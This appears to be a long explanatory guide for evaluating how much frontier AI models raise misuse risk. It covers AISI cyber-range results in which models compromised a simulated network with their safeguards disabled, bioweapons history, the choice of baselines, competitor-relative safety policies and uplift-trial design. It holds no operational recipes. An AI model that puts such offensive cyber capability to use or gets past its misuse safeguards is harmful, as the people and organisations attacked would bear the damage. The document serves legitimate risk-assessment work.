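AISI has since built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 74%.

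These results remove one reason for discounting the earlier tests, which was that the models only had to find a path laid for them. They also suggest that the labour needed for an attack inside a network may no longer limit attackers much. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

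But Zero Energy lacked several defences. It had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. AISI had turned off a Windows security feature because it did not work well in the simulation, and had disabled the models' own safeguards against misuse. A network configuration error also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, although they had no login details. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether they could have gained initial access. AISI plans to correct this by testing one starting position outside the network and another inside it.

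According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" for the two models' capabilities. More computing power or human guidance could improve their performance. Even so, the success rate in the simulation may overstate how often the models would succeed against a defended organisation, where an alert security team could stop an attack that worked every time in the simulation.

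Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, similarly cautions in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that the result does not prove AI can reliably compromise any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. He also notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. An organisation with weak security and nobody monitoring its network therefore has little reason to dismiss the test because it had no defenders.

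### Groups that sought biological and chemical weapons

No one can run a comparable end-to-end test for a biological or chemical attack, so assessors rely more on history. The best-documented case is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group that had thousands of followers, great wealth and its own laboratories. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned former members for *Aum Shinrikyo: Insights Into How Terrorists Develop Biological and Chemical Weapons* (2011), a Center for a New American Security report.

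Aum Shinrikyo tried for several years to produce and spread biological agents, in a programme led by a former graduate student in the life sciences, but its biological attacks caused no known deaths. The group had problems at more than one stage, from acquiring suitable material to releasing it, so an assessor can't assume that fixing any one problem would have led to success.

The chemical programme went further. With a trained chemist in charge, Aum made the nerve agent sarin and used it in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing about 20 people. But its large production plant never worked as planned, and its methods of release were crude. Danzig and colleagues concluded that chemical weapons were more accessible than biological ones to a group of this kind. Both programmes had the same leaders, money and secrecy, which suggests that neither funding nor motivation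 was the main limit on the biological work.

Aum's organisation also limited what it could do. Its leader had the authority to begin an ambitious programme and keep funding it after repeated failures. But members owed their positions partly to loyalty, secrecy cut them off from outside criticism, and fear of the police repeatedly disrupted the work. Better technical advice would not have removed these problems.

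The American-led invasion of Afghanistan and later arrests broke up Al-Qaeda's biological programme before it produced a usable weapon. *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat: Hype or Reality?* (2010), by the former American intelligence officer Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, describes how the group recruited people with scientific training and set up work in Afghanistan before 2001. It is impossible to know whether the group would have failed anyway through lack of skill.

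What counts as limiting an attacker also depends on how much harm the threat model describes. In 1984, followers of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh made 751 people ill in Oregon by contaminating restaurant food, and no one died. An assessor studying local outbreaks would have to count this as a success, even though one studying mass-casualty weapons might count it as a failure.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

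Much of the disagreement about biological weapons concerns tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through experience and seldom write down. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the need for it is a strong barrier to developing these weapons. She compares the Soviet and American state programmes with smaller, covert ones, including those of Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo. Even well-funded programmes struggled to turn scientific information into weapons, and Soviet specialists who moved work to a new site needed more than written instructions to reproduce earlier results.

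In her account, teams hold part of this knowledge collectively. People with different skills have to work together for years, exchange results freely and solve problems as they arise. Secrecy makes this harder, because a covert group splits up its staff, restricts what they can tell each other and may have to move or stop work to avoid discovery. If she is right, an assessor who counts only the available materials and published information will overestimate the threat.

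In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025), Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argue that safety assessments have exaggerated the need for tacit knowledge and have therefore underestimated AI models. Their examples include the Norwegian extremist who taught himself to make explosives before carrying out the attacks of July 2011. They also argue that much of what people call tacit knowledge can be put into words, and report that three models from 2024 could accurately describe the elements needed for a demanding laboratory task.

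The two sides partly mean different things by "tacit knowledge". Some know-how is unwritten only because no one has bothered to record it, or because experts assume everyone knows it. A model can convey this kind and, unlike a printed procedure, can answer questions when something goes wrong. Other know-how consists of physical skill or a team's ability to work together, and a description may help only a little with it.

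These cases do not establish how common each kind is. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence comes largely from ambitious programmes that predate modern AI, so it cannot show how much a good model would have helped them. The Norwegian case shows that one determined person could learn a dangerous skill alone, but explosives differ from biology, and a single success does not show how many others tried and failed. A model's accurate description of the work is also not evidence that a reader could do it. In the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models, few novices succeeded, with or without a model.

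The organisational barrier could weaken even if models teach no physical skills. If a model let two people do work that had required ten, the group would have fewer members to coordinate and fewer who might talk to the police. But it would gain little if the remaining work still required specialists it could not recruit. An assessor should therefore consider how a model changes the size of the team as well as each member's ability.

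### How firmly to name a limit, and for how long

An assessor can be fairly confident that a step limits attackers when different kinds of evidence agree, the evidence concerns the kind of attacker in the threat model, and the assessor can see no easy way around the step. Few assessments meet all three conditions. Repeated tests now give good evidence that the leading models can carry out the steps after initial access on undefended networks. There is much less evidence about defended networks because the public tests have left out the defenders.

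Historically, groups without experienced, well-organised staff have generally found work on biological weapons very hard. This record is not enough to estimate a precise probability for any step, because the cases are few, the groups differed and some stopped for reasons other than skill.

The limits on attackers also change as tools improve. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, distinguishes between two skills an attacker needs, finding a software flaw and building an exploit for it. AI models before Mythos Preview were already good at finding flaws. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests, most of which measure exploit building, and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend.

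The evidence for a similar jump in finding flaws is weaker. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations in May 2026 were 262% above their 2025 baseline, but these organisations had also begun to spend far more on looking for them. When the maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, had Mythos Preview examine their code, it found only one minor flaw. For an attacker who already had a supply of flaws, the gain came at the harder step of exploiting them.

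Attackers may face different limits at the same time because they have access to different models. In the joint test by AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit in 41 attempts, while the leading models achieved it in 20 on average. An attacker relying on Kimi K3 may still be limited by the difficulty of building exploits when one with unrestricted access to a leading model is limited by the difficulty of getting in and avoiding detection.

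That difference may not last long. AISI estimated in mid-2026 that the best freely downloadable models trailed the leading closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capability, though it could not tell whether the downloadable models would match the most recent jumps as quickly. An assessor who relies on a limiting step should therefore record the date, the model version and the kind of attacker the judgment applies to, and review the judgment when any of these changes. Even a new version of an existing model can be enough to change it, as the two results for Mythos Preview show.

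## Choosing what to compare the model with

After finding the step that limits an attack, assessors need to decide what attackers could already do at that step without the new model. This choice can determine the assessment's outcome. In the invented figures below, attackers with the new model and every other available tool succeed at a step 50% of the time, and the apparent uplift ranges from 2 to 30 percentage points depending on what attackers have in the comparison case.

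| Baseline | Success rate | Apparent uplift | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet search only | 20% | 30 points | Does the model help a person more than a search engine does? |
| Everything except modern AI | 30% | 20 points | How much has AI added in total, including this model? |
| The same, plus the developer's previous model | 42% | 8 points | What has changed since this developer's last release? |
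| Everything except modern AI, plus a competitor's model | 46% | 4 points | What would people who already use the competitor's model gain? |
| All current tools, including open-weight models | 48% | 2 points | What would this release add today? |

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run.

### When each baseline misleads

An internet search baseline is easy to reproduce in a test, but it can overstate the model's uplift because real attackers may also have specialist software, private forums and hired help. Search engines also now often show AI-written answers, so search is no longer a clean baseline without AI.

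Assessors can build a baseline without AI from the history of real attacks. Murray and colleagues first use past attack frequency, case studies and incident reports to estimate the risk without language models, and then estimate what the models add. This comparison shows how much AI as a whole has changed the risk. It is misleading if an assessor attributes the whole change to a single release, because attackers may already get most of that help elsewhere.

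This baseline also becomes harder to establish every year. Recent incidents include some by attackers who used AI, and older ones involved different targets and defences. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a fixed historical standard does not reflect changes in threats that are unrelated to AI. An assessor can reduce this problem by removing only the newer AI models from the comparison case and keeping today's targets and defences.

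An assessor deciding on a single release needs a baseline of all current tools, because the decision depends on what withholding the model would prevent. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools and proprietary models. The comparison can understate uplift if the assessor counts tools that attackers do not know about or cannot use. For example, a competitor's model with strong safeguards belongs in the baseline only to the extent that attackers can get past those safeguards.

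The result of the comparison can also change over time. A downloadable model might add little at release because a hosted service offers the same help. If the company running that service later blocks the misuse, the downloadable model will still be available and will add more than it did before.

Comparing a model with its predecessor takes little effort and shows whether earlier safety results still apply. But finding that the new model is no more dangerous is reassuring only if the predecessor was acceptably safe. The comparison can also miss a change in access. If a developer lets people download a model it previously only hosted, the model's capabilities stay the same, but users can now remove the safeguards.

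*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that some developers use human performance as the baseline. This measures capability rather than uplift, and a model's own score poorly predicts how much it helps a novice.

### The 2024 framework for marginal risk

Much of the demand for an explicit baseline goes back to Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They were writing about open-weight models, and asked how much these add to the risk from closed models or older technology. They proposed six steps:

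1. Name the threat, including the likely attackers and their resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They concluded that none of the six showed on its own that open models had increased the risk to society, not that the studies were wrong. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes one MIT study as a cautionary tale. The study found that language models could supply information relevant to biological weapons, but it did not compare the models with a web search.

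The main cyber example in the framework is the automated search for software flaws. Attackers were using fuzzing tools, which feed a program large numbers of unexpected inputs to find ones that make it fail, long before language models existed. Defenders use them too, and can repair flaws before anyone exploits them. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from open models to be low. They knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully automated this search with open models, and they cited research in which language models extended the coverage of OSS-Fuzz, a popular fuzzing tool.

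Kapoor and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about altered sexual images of real people. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but open models let people without technical skill produce them and could be adapted to depict a specific person. These models had already caused clear harm, and the researchers saw no easy defence. In both cases an older tool could do a version of the same job, but that alone was not enough to determine how much the new one added.

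The low rating for fuzzing assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. The ability of leading 2026 models to build exploits makes it doubtful that the balance has stayed the same. The rating also covered only the search for flaws, and Kapoor and colleagues said that other cyber risks, such as creating malware, needed their own analysis. An assessor can still use the six steps but should not reuse the 2024 rating for a current model.

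One objection to the framework is that it puts the burden of proof on those who claim a model adds risk. If a study shows that a model can write convincing fraudulent emails, the case for added risk is incomplete under the framework until someone examines existing defences, such as spam filters. That is a sound rule for judging a study. But if nobody has tested the filters, the added risk is unknown, and an assessor who records it as zero is mistaking a lack of evidence for evidence of safety. This mistake matters most for open-weight models, because developers cannot recall them.

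Another dispute is over how much safer closed models are than downloadable ones. A company that hosts a model can look at a customer's other requests and close the account, but a developer can do neither once someone is running a downloaded copy. However, the company may not recognise the misuse, because a fraudulent email may contain nothing suspicious except a link that the attacker adds later. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want analysts to examine the safeguards of closed models instead of assuming that they work.

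They also acknowledge that the framework cannot settle a release decision by itself. It has no method for weighing a model's benefits against its risks, does not cover threats that nobody has thought of, and cannot make developers and other companies coordinate.

### Why equal scores can hide uplift

Suppose that existing tools solve 60% of cases at a step and that a new model, working alone, also solves 60%. The equal scores seem to suggest that the model adds nothing. In fact, the uplift depends on how many of the same cases they solve. If existing tools solve a share a, the model solves a share b, and both solve a share c, then an attacker with access to both can solve

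a + b − c

and the uplift is b − c, the share of cases that only the model solves. The equal scores are compatible with anything from no uplift to 40 points:

| How the successes overlap | Solved by both | Solved by at least one | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| They solve the same cases | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Their successes are independent | 36% | 84% | 24 points |
| They overlap as little as possible | 20% | 100% | 40 points |

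A weaker model can add more than a stronger one. If a model solves only 30% of cases, but existing tools can solve none of that 30%, the uplift is 30 percentage points.

These figures assume that the attacker can recognise a correct answer. If the attacker instead chooses at random whenever only one of the two answers is right, and the successes are independent, the 24-point uplift disappears. Both answers are right in 36% of cases and exactly one is right in 48%, so the attacker succeeds in 36% plus half of 48%, which is 60%. An attacker who can test an answer quickly, as is often possible with computer code, will therefore gain more from a second source than one who has to wait weeks to learn whether a step worked.

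The uplift can also exceed the figures in the table. A tool might find the right document and a model might explain it, together solving a case that neither could solve alone. Assessors therefore can't reliably calculate uplift from two separate scores, so testers need to measure what people achieve using both together.

A larger baseline usually leaves less for the new model to add. Suppose an existing open-weight model also solves 60% of cases, independently of the older tools, which brings the baseline to 84%. If the new model's successes are independent of both, it raises the total to 93.6%, an uplift of 9.6 points instead of 24. In practice, models trained on similar data probably fail on many of the same cases, which would make the uplift even smaller.

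### Public information that attackers fail to use

An attacker may have access to information without finding it, trusting it or understanding it. Suppose the internet contains the answers to 90% of the problems at some step. A novice finds half of those answers, picks the right answer over wrong ones in 60% of those cases, and understands it well enough to use it in half of the cases that remain. The novice solves 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.50, or 13.5%, of the problems.

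Now suppose a model supplies only information that was already public, but raises the novice's chance of finding the answer to 90% and of understanding it to 70%. The novice then solves 34% of the problems. An assessor who checked only whether the model's answers were available online would report no uplift.

A model that gives wrong answers in a confident tone could also make the novice less likely to trust the right one.

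Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 in which language models did not significantly increase people's access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet. They add that information may not be a major barrier to such attacks. This is a reason to worry less about a model that repeats public facts, but equally a reason to take less comfort from those facts already being public, because a model could still help with whatever the real barrier is.

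California faced this issue when it drafted SB 53, its 2025 law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists an exemption for risks from information that a model produces if a public source contains it in substantially the same form. Under the enacted law, that source cannot be a foundation model, a category of general-purpose models that includes the most advanced ones. So a developer cannot claim the exemption merely because a competitor's model gives the same answer.

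The exemption is reasonable for a model that repeats an encyclopedia entry, but less so for one that combines scattered facts, corrects a user's mistake or adapts advice to the user's equipment. Such help is arguably not in "substantially the same form" as anything public, even if every fact in it is public. The exemption also covers only information, so it gives little guidance about a model that carries out a task itself.

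### How small increases accumulate

A baseline that includes the latest models moves up with each release. Suppose a developer may release a model only if it raises risk by no more than 20% over the previous one, and ten releases in a row each raise it by 15%. Every release passes, but together they multiply the risk by about four (1.15¹⁰). If the baseline were fixed before the first release, the second release would fail, because two 15% rises compound to 32%.

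If expected harm started at $1 million a year and each release raised it by 15%, the first release would add $150,000 and the tenth about $528,000, or about three and a half times as much. Ten releases would roughly quadruple expected harm. A developer could reach the same total with twenty releases of about 7% each, so a limit on the increase from each release does little unless someone also limits the number of releases.

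With several developers, the total can grow even faster. If ten of them each raised the overall risk by 1% a month, the risk would more than triple in a year, although no single increase would look significant.

In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) reviewed developers' safety policies and found that developers did not consistently specify whether they used a pre-AI or a post-AI baseline. They argue that a shift to post-AI baselines could make every model look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. They recommend that developers state their baseline, disclose more about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable.

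Developers also have to decide whose models a post-AI baseline includes. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that it is often unclear whether a company's baseline includes its own earlier systems or only its competitors'. If the baseline includes the company's own systems, the company can release a model that adds to the risk and then count the added risk as part of the baseline when it assesses the next model.

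A fixed baseline also has drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum warns that it could hold back a developer whose competitors use weaker safeguards, and that developers may be unable to sustain it without shared standards. But measuring against a fixed baseline does not by itself commit a developer to any decision. A developer can report that AI has quadrupled a risk since 2023 and still argue that withholding its next model would prevent little of that risk.

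### Safety policies that depend on competitors

Many developers have published safety frameworks, which set out how they will assess and limit the most serious risks from their models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a review for the non-profit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found that thirteen organisations had a framework by October 2025, and that at least six referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors. Anthropic has since changed its approach, most recently in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The table gives the date of each version because developers revise these documents often; Anthropic alone issued five versions between February and July 2026.

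| Developer | Version | How other models affect the assessment or the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Sets out plans for its own safeguards, and makes further commitments that apply if it is confident that relevant competitors are following its stricter industry-wide recommendations |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | May adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with similarly dangerous capabilities and lacks comparable safeguards |
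| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | May adjust security if a model is not meaningfully different in capability from public models with weaker security |
| Meta | February 2025 | Treats a risk as critical only if the attack would not happen without this particular model |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Considers the gain over current tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Considers the gain over public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

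OpenAI can use its clause only if it rigorously confirms what the other developer has done, judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announces the change publicly. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

Meta's wording is the most restrictive about what counts as a risk. If two models can each make the same attack possible, an attacker without one could use the other, so on a literal reading neither model meets the test. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

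In September 2025, Google DeepMind removed a line from its safety framework saying that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised the same revision for letting the company use comparisons with competitors to justify releasing a model.

Anthropic's change largely reversed the default. Its May 2025 policy required strong safeguards, which Anthropic said it might lower if a competitor reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot follow unilaterally. Its commitments related to competitors, listed in an appendix, are aimed at following those recommendations when others do.

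*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary on the change from February 2026, points out that earlier versions of the policy had always said Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that admitting such constraints is better than keeping promises a company will not follow, but warns that other companies could use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

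Anthropic uses a fixed baseline to judge whether a model has reached its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. It compares a team using the new model with a team in a world that has, for example, only the best AI models of 2023. However, some of its commitments about how to respond depend on competitors.

### The case for comparing with competitors

Safeguards may block legitimate researchers, take staff away from other safety work and drive customers to competitors. If attackers can get the same help from an equally capable model without safeguards, a developer's safeguards may cause these problems while preventing almost no harm.

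Anthropic also argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

The argument is strongest when the other model is open-weight and tests have shown that it is equally capable. No one can withdraw an open-weight model, and protecting the new model against theft achieves less if thieves can download an equivalent for free. According to Williams and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to allow this comparison for security measures, but it is less clear whether the code allows it for safety measures.

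The comparison is weaker when the competitor hosts its model, because the competitor could strengthen its safeguards at any time. If a developer had already relaxed its own safeguards, its model would then be the easier one to misuse.

### Objections to the comparison

A developer has to know that the other model is as capable as its own and has weaker safeguards. Both are hard to establish from outside. Williams and colleagues note that in May 2025 Anthropic could not yet say whether its own Claude Opus 4 had passed a capability threshold. A developer will usually know far less about a competitor's model, and has a commercial reason to conclude that the competitor is careless.

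Even if the developer is right about both, weakening its safeguards leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only under certain conditions. Williams and colleagues name three and doubt all of them:

- Attackers know that the other model can help them.
- They can switch to it easily.
- They gain nothing by using the two models together.

Suppose 100 would-be attackers use a popular model with strong safeguards. An equally capable model without safeguards exists, but only 30 of the attackers know about it and have the computers and skill to run it. If the popular model's developer removes its safeguards, the other 70 gain help they did not have. The third condition fails whenever the two models solve different cases. If two models each solve 60% of cases and their successes are statistically independent, they can solve 84% between them, so an attacker who already has one may still gain a lot from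 the other.

The comparison with competing models fails more clearly for accidents. If a model sometimes gives harmful medical advice, it puts its own users at risk even if a competitor's model has the same fault.

Comparison with competitors can also lower standards, because one careless developer can give all the others a reason to relax. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer would keep it from falling below the weakest one, but the promise sets no minimum margin. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* raises the related concern that if companies count competitors' future systems, each might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

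Individual contributions to a risk can also look small even when their total is large. Suppose that three developers each have an independent 80% chance of leaving the same dangerous capability unprotected, so the chance that at least one does is 99.2%. If one developer guaranteed protection, the chance would fall only to 96%. Each developer can therefore say that its own effort hardly matters, even though the chance would fall to zero if all three guaranteed protection.

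Williams and colleagues illustrate this with a worker who was employed at five asbestos mines, none of which provided protection, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each owner could say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway because of the other four mines. Some courts would still hold every owner liable. Williams and colleagues suggest that AI developers might face similar claims, but do not offer a full legal analysis.

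A further objection is moral, since people do not usually accept "others are doing it too" as an excuse for endangering third parties. A laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic would not become acceptable because a second laboratory was equally careless. It is also hard to imagine an aviation regulator letting an airline cut its safety measures because a competitor had more fatal crashes. European transport regulators do compare new systems with existing ones, but they require a new system to be at least as safe as the current state of the art, which prevents standards from falling.

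The laboratory example fits accidents better than misuse. Two careless laboratories are about twice as likely to have an accident as one, but a second model may add almost nothing for an attacker who already has everything useful from the first. This reply depends on the same three conditions, though, and the asbestos example shows that someone who contributes only a little may still be responsible even when those conditions hold.

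When a few developers share a risk, each one's share can still be large. If the total risk of a catastrophe were 1% a year and five developers contributed equally, each would account for 0.2 percentage points. A society that would not accept a 1% risk might not accept 0.2% either. Comparing each developer only with the others also ignores the possibility that they could agree to limit the total.

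Despite these objections, comparison with a competitor's model can support the narrow claim that particular safeguards on a particular model would prevent little misuse. This requires the developer to have tested the competitor's model and shown that the relevant attackers can and would switch to it. Even then, the comparison cannot show that the overall risk is acceptable.

### Reporting two baselines

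An assessor should report uplift against both a fixed old baseline and a current one. In the first table above, the new model adds 2 points to what attackers can do with all current tools, and AI as a whole has added 20 points. A developer can use the 2-point figure to decide whether withholding this model would prevent harm, while developers, regulators and defenders can use the 20-point figure to decide whether the total increase now calls for action.

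The assessor should define the fixed baseline by a date and the tools available then, and should not move the date when a new model comes out. For the current baseline, the assessor should list the models by version, and state whether the list includes the developer's own earlier releases and how easily attackers can get past the models' safeguards. Both comparisons should use the same attackers, targets and defences, so that only the tools differ.

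If attackers still have all the old tools, and the newer ones have not made them worse at the task, uplift against the old baseline will be at least as large as uplift against the current one. Smaller uplift against the old baseline suggests sampling error, a difference between the tests, or newer tools that mislead their users.

When the current figure is small and the fixed one is large, the developer may be right that its release changes little, but it should still compare the fixed figure with the action level. If the fixed figure is above that level, withholding one model would leave most of the added risk in place, so the response may have to involve several developers or stronger defences.

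## Measuring how much a model helps people

An uplift trial compares people who have a model with similar people who do not. Testers recruit participants who resemble the attackers in the threat model, randomly divide them into groups, give everyone the same task, and grade the results without knowing who had the model. The difference in success between the groups is the measured uplift. It depends on both the model and the testers' choices at each stage.

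### Design choices that change the result

Testers first decide who takes part. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's trial of a pre-release model, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. For all but nuclear weapons, participants had to have taken at least one relevant college course but not completed a degree in the field. Gupta and colleagues argued that people without any training could not act on a model's advice, and that including experts would inflate the measured uplift. The second reason is doubtful, because random assignment puts similar numbers of experts in both groups, so their existing ability largely cancels out. A better reason to exclude experts is that the trial was meant to measure who becomes newly capable. A threat model about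 skilled attackers would need a separate trial with experts as participants.

Uplift is measured against a baseline set by the tools the control group can use. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account of Active Site's laboratory trial. The researchers blocked AI tools on the control group's devices and network, and let participants read online forums but not post questions. A real novice could ask for help, so the ban on posting may have made the baseline too weak and the measured uplift too large.

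Secret use of a model by the control group lowers the measured uplift. Suppose a model raises success from 10% to 30%, but a fifth of the control group secretly uses it. The control group then succeeds 14% of the time, and the measured uplift falls from 20 points to 16. In Active Site's trial, 4 of the 76 people in the control group admitted occasionally using AI, and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions.

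The task must be hard enough for a model to make a difference. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience to perform a common procedure with bacteria. On the first attempt, three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded, compared with one of the five with only the internet. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. Experts helped anyone who was stuck, which probably narrowed the gap. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the task was too easy and recommended tasks that almost nobody in the control group can complete. But if almost nobody with the model can complete the task either, the trial yields too few successes to compare.

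Random assignment keeps people who like using AI, and who may differ in other ways, from all ending up in one group. In a computer-based trial with 57 novices, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, randomly assigned 47 people to work with or without models and had the other ten alternate between the two. Alternating cancels out differences in ability because each person is compared with themselves. However, someone who learns biology from a model on Monday still knows it when working without one on Tuesday, which would make the measured uplift too small.

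Training in how to use the model also matters. Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of training before assigning them to groups, so the training could not explain a difference between the groups. A real attacker might practise for months, so a trial with inexperienced users could underestimate how much the model would help that attacker. In the trial, participants who used the models more did not succeed more often at the task with the most data. This is only weak evidence that practice doesn't help, because the people who struggled most may also have asked the most questions.

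A trial with the model's safeguards on measures how much the released product helps, while a trial with them off measures how much the model could help someone who bypassed them or stole the model. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests. In the computer-based trial, 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty getting past the safeguards, so for these users the two kinds of trial might have given similar results.

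Models may also change during a trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the version so that any effect can be attributed to a specific model. Hong and colleagues instead added new models as companies released them, including GPT-5 about three-quarters of the way through. This is closer to what an attacker would do, but it makes attribution harder.

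Graders should not know which group produced the work. This is fairly easy to arrange with laboratory samples, which Active Site's staff coded and mixed before assessment, but harder with written work. Amazon's staff removed phrases such as "the LLM told me" from participants' plans, but a grader might still recognise a model's style. Zhang and colleagues found that answers written with models were about 38 words longer on average and contained more step-by-step lists. Graders might also give a fluent answer more credit than its content deserves.

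Testers should decide before the trial what result will count as uplift. If they measure 20 unrelated outcomes and the model affects none of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before participants began. They later lowered the standard for one task because participants had received too little material to meet it, but did so before learning who had used the models.

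### The laboratory trial of 153 novices

Hong and colleagues ran the trial for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each. They assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 people to use the internet alone. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of experience in the main laboratory methods. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The organisers chose harmless materials for the tasks, which together stood in for the work of producing a virus.

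The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Of the people with models, 5.2% succeeded at all three, compared with 6.6% of people with the internet alone. The table also shows the results for single tasks. Most of the percentages below are calculated from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues published for these tasks.

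| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

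People with models did better at four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The closest was in growing cells, where a gap at least this large in favour of people with models would appear by chance about 6% of the time if the models made no difference. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, this gap was larger (80% against 62.5%) and was statistically significant at the 5% level. This suggests that models may have helped, but excluding people who dropped out can distort the comparison if the model affected who stayed.

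The results also show that success at one task can be strongly correlated with success at another. People had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus, so completing the core tasks meant succeeding at both DNA assembly and virus production. If success at the two had been independent, about 2.8% of people with models and 2.2% of people without them would have completed all the core tasks. The actual rate was about twice as high for people with models and three times as high for people without them, which suggests that a few capable people did well at both.

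After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI help multiplies success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that it increases success. This estimate uses more of the data than any single comparison, but it applies to one task rather than the whole sequence. It also assumes that results on one task are evidence about the others, even for tasks as different as handling liquids and assembling DNA.

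The models seem to have helped people get started more than finish. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 smaller steps, and a larger share of the group with models completed each step except the last one in DNA assembly. People with models requested their first materials for DNA assembly sooner, but were no more likely to request the right ones, because the models often made mistakes about sequences and materials. People with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average.

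Over the eight weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models helped, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because some of what a novice needs to learn is easier to pick up by watching than by reading.

### How many participants a trial needs

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. For a comparison of two success rates, p₁ without the model and p₂ with it, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

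n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

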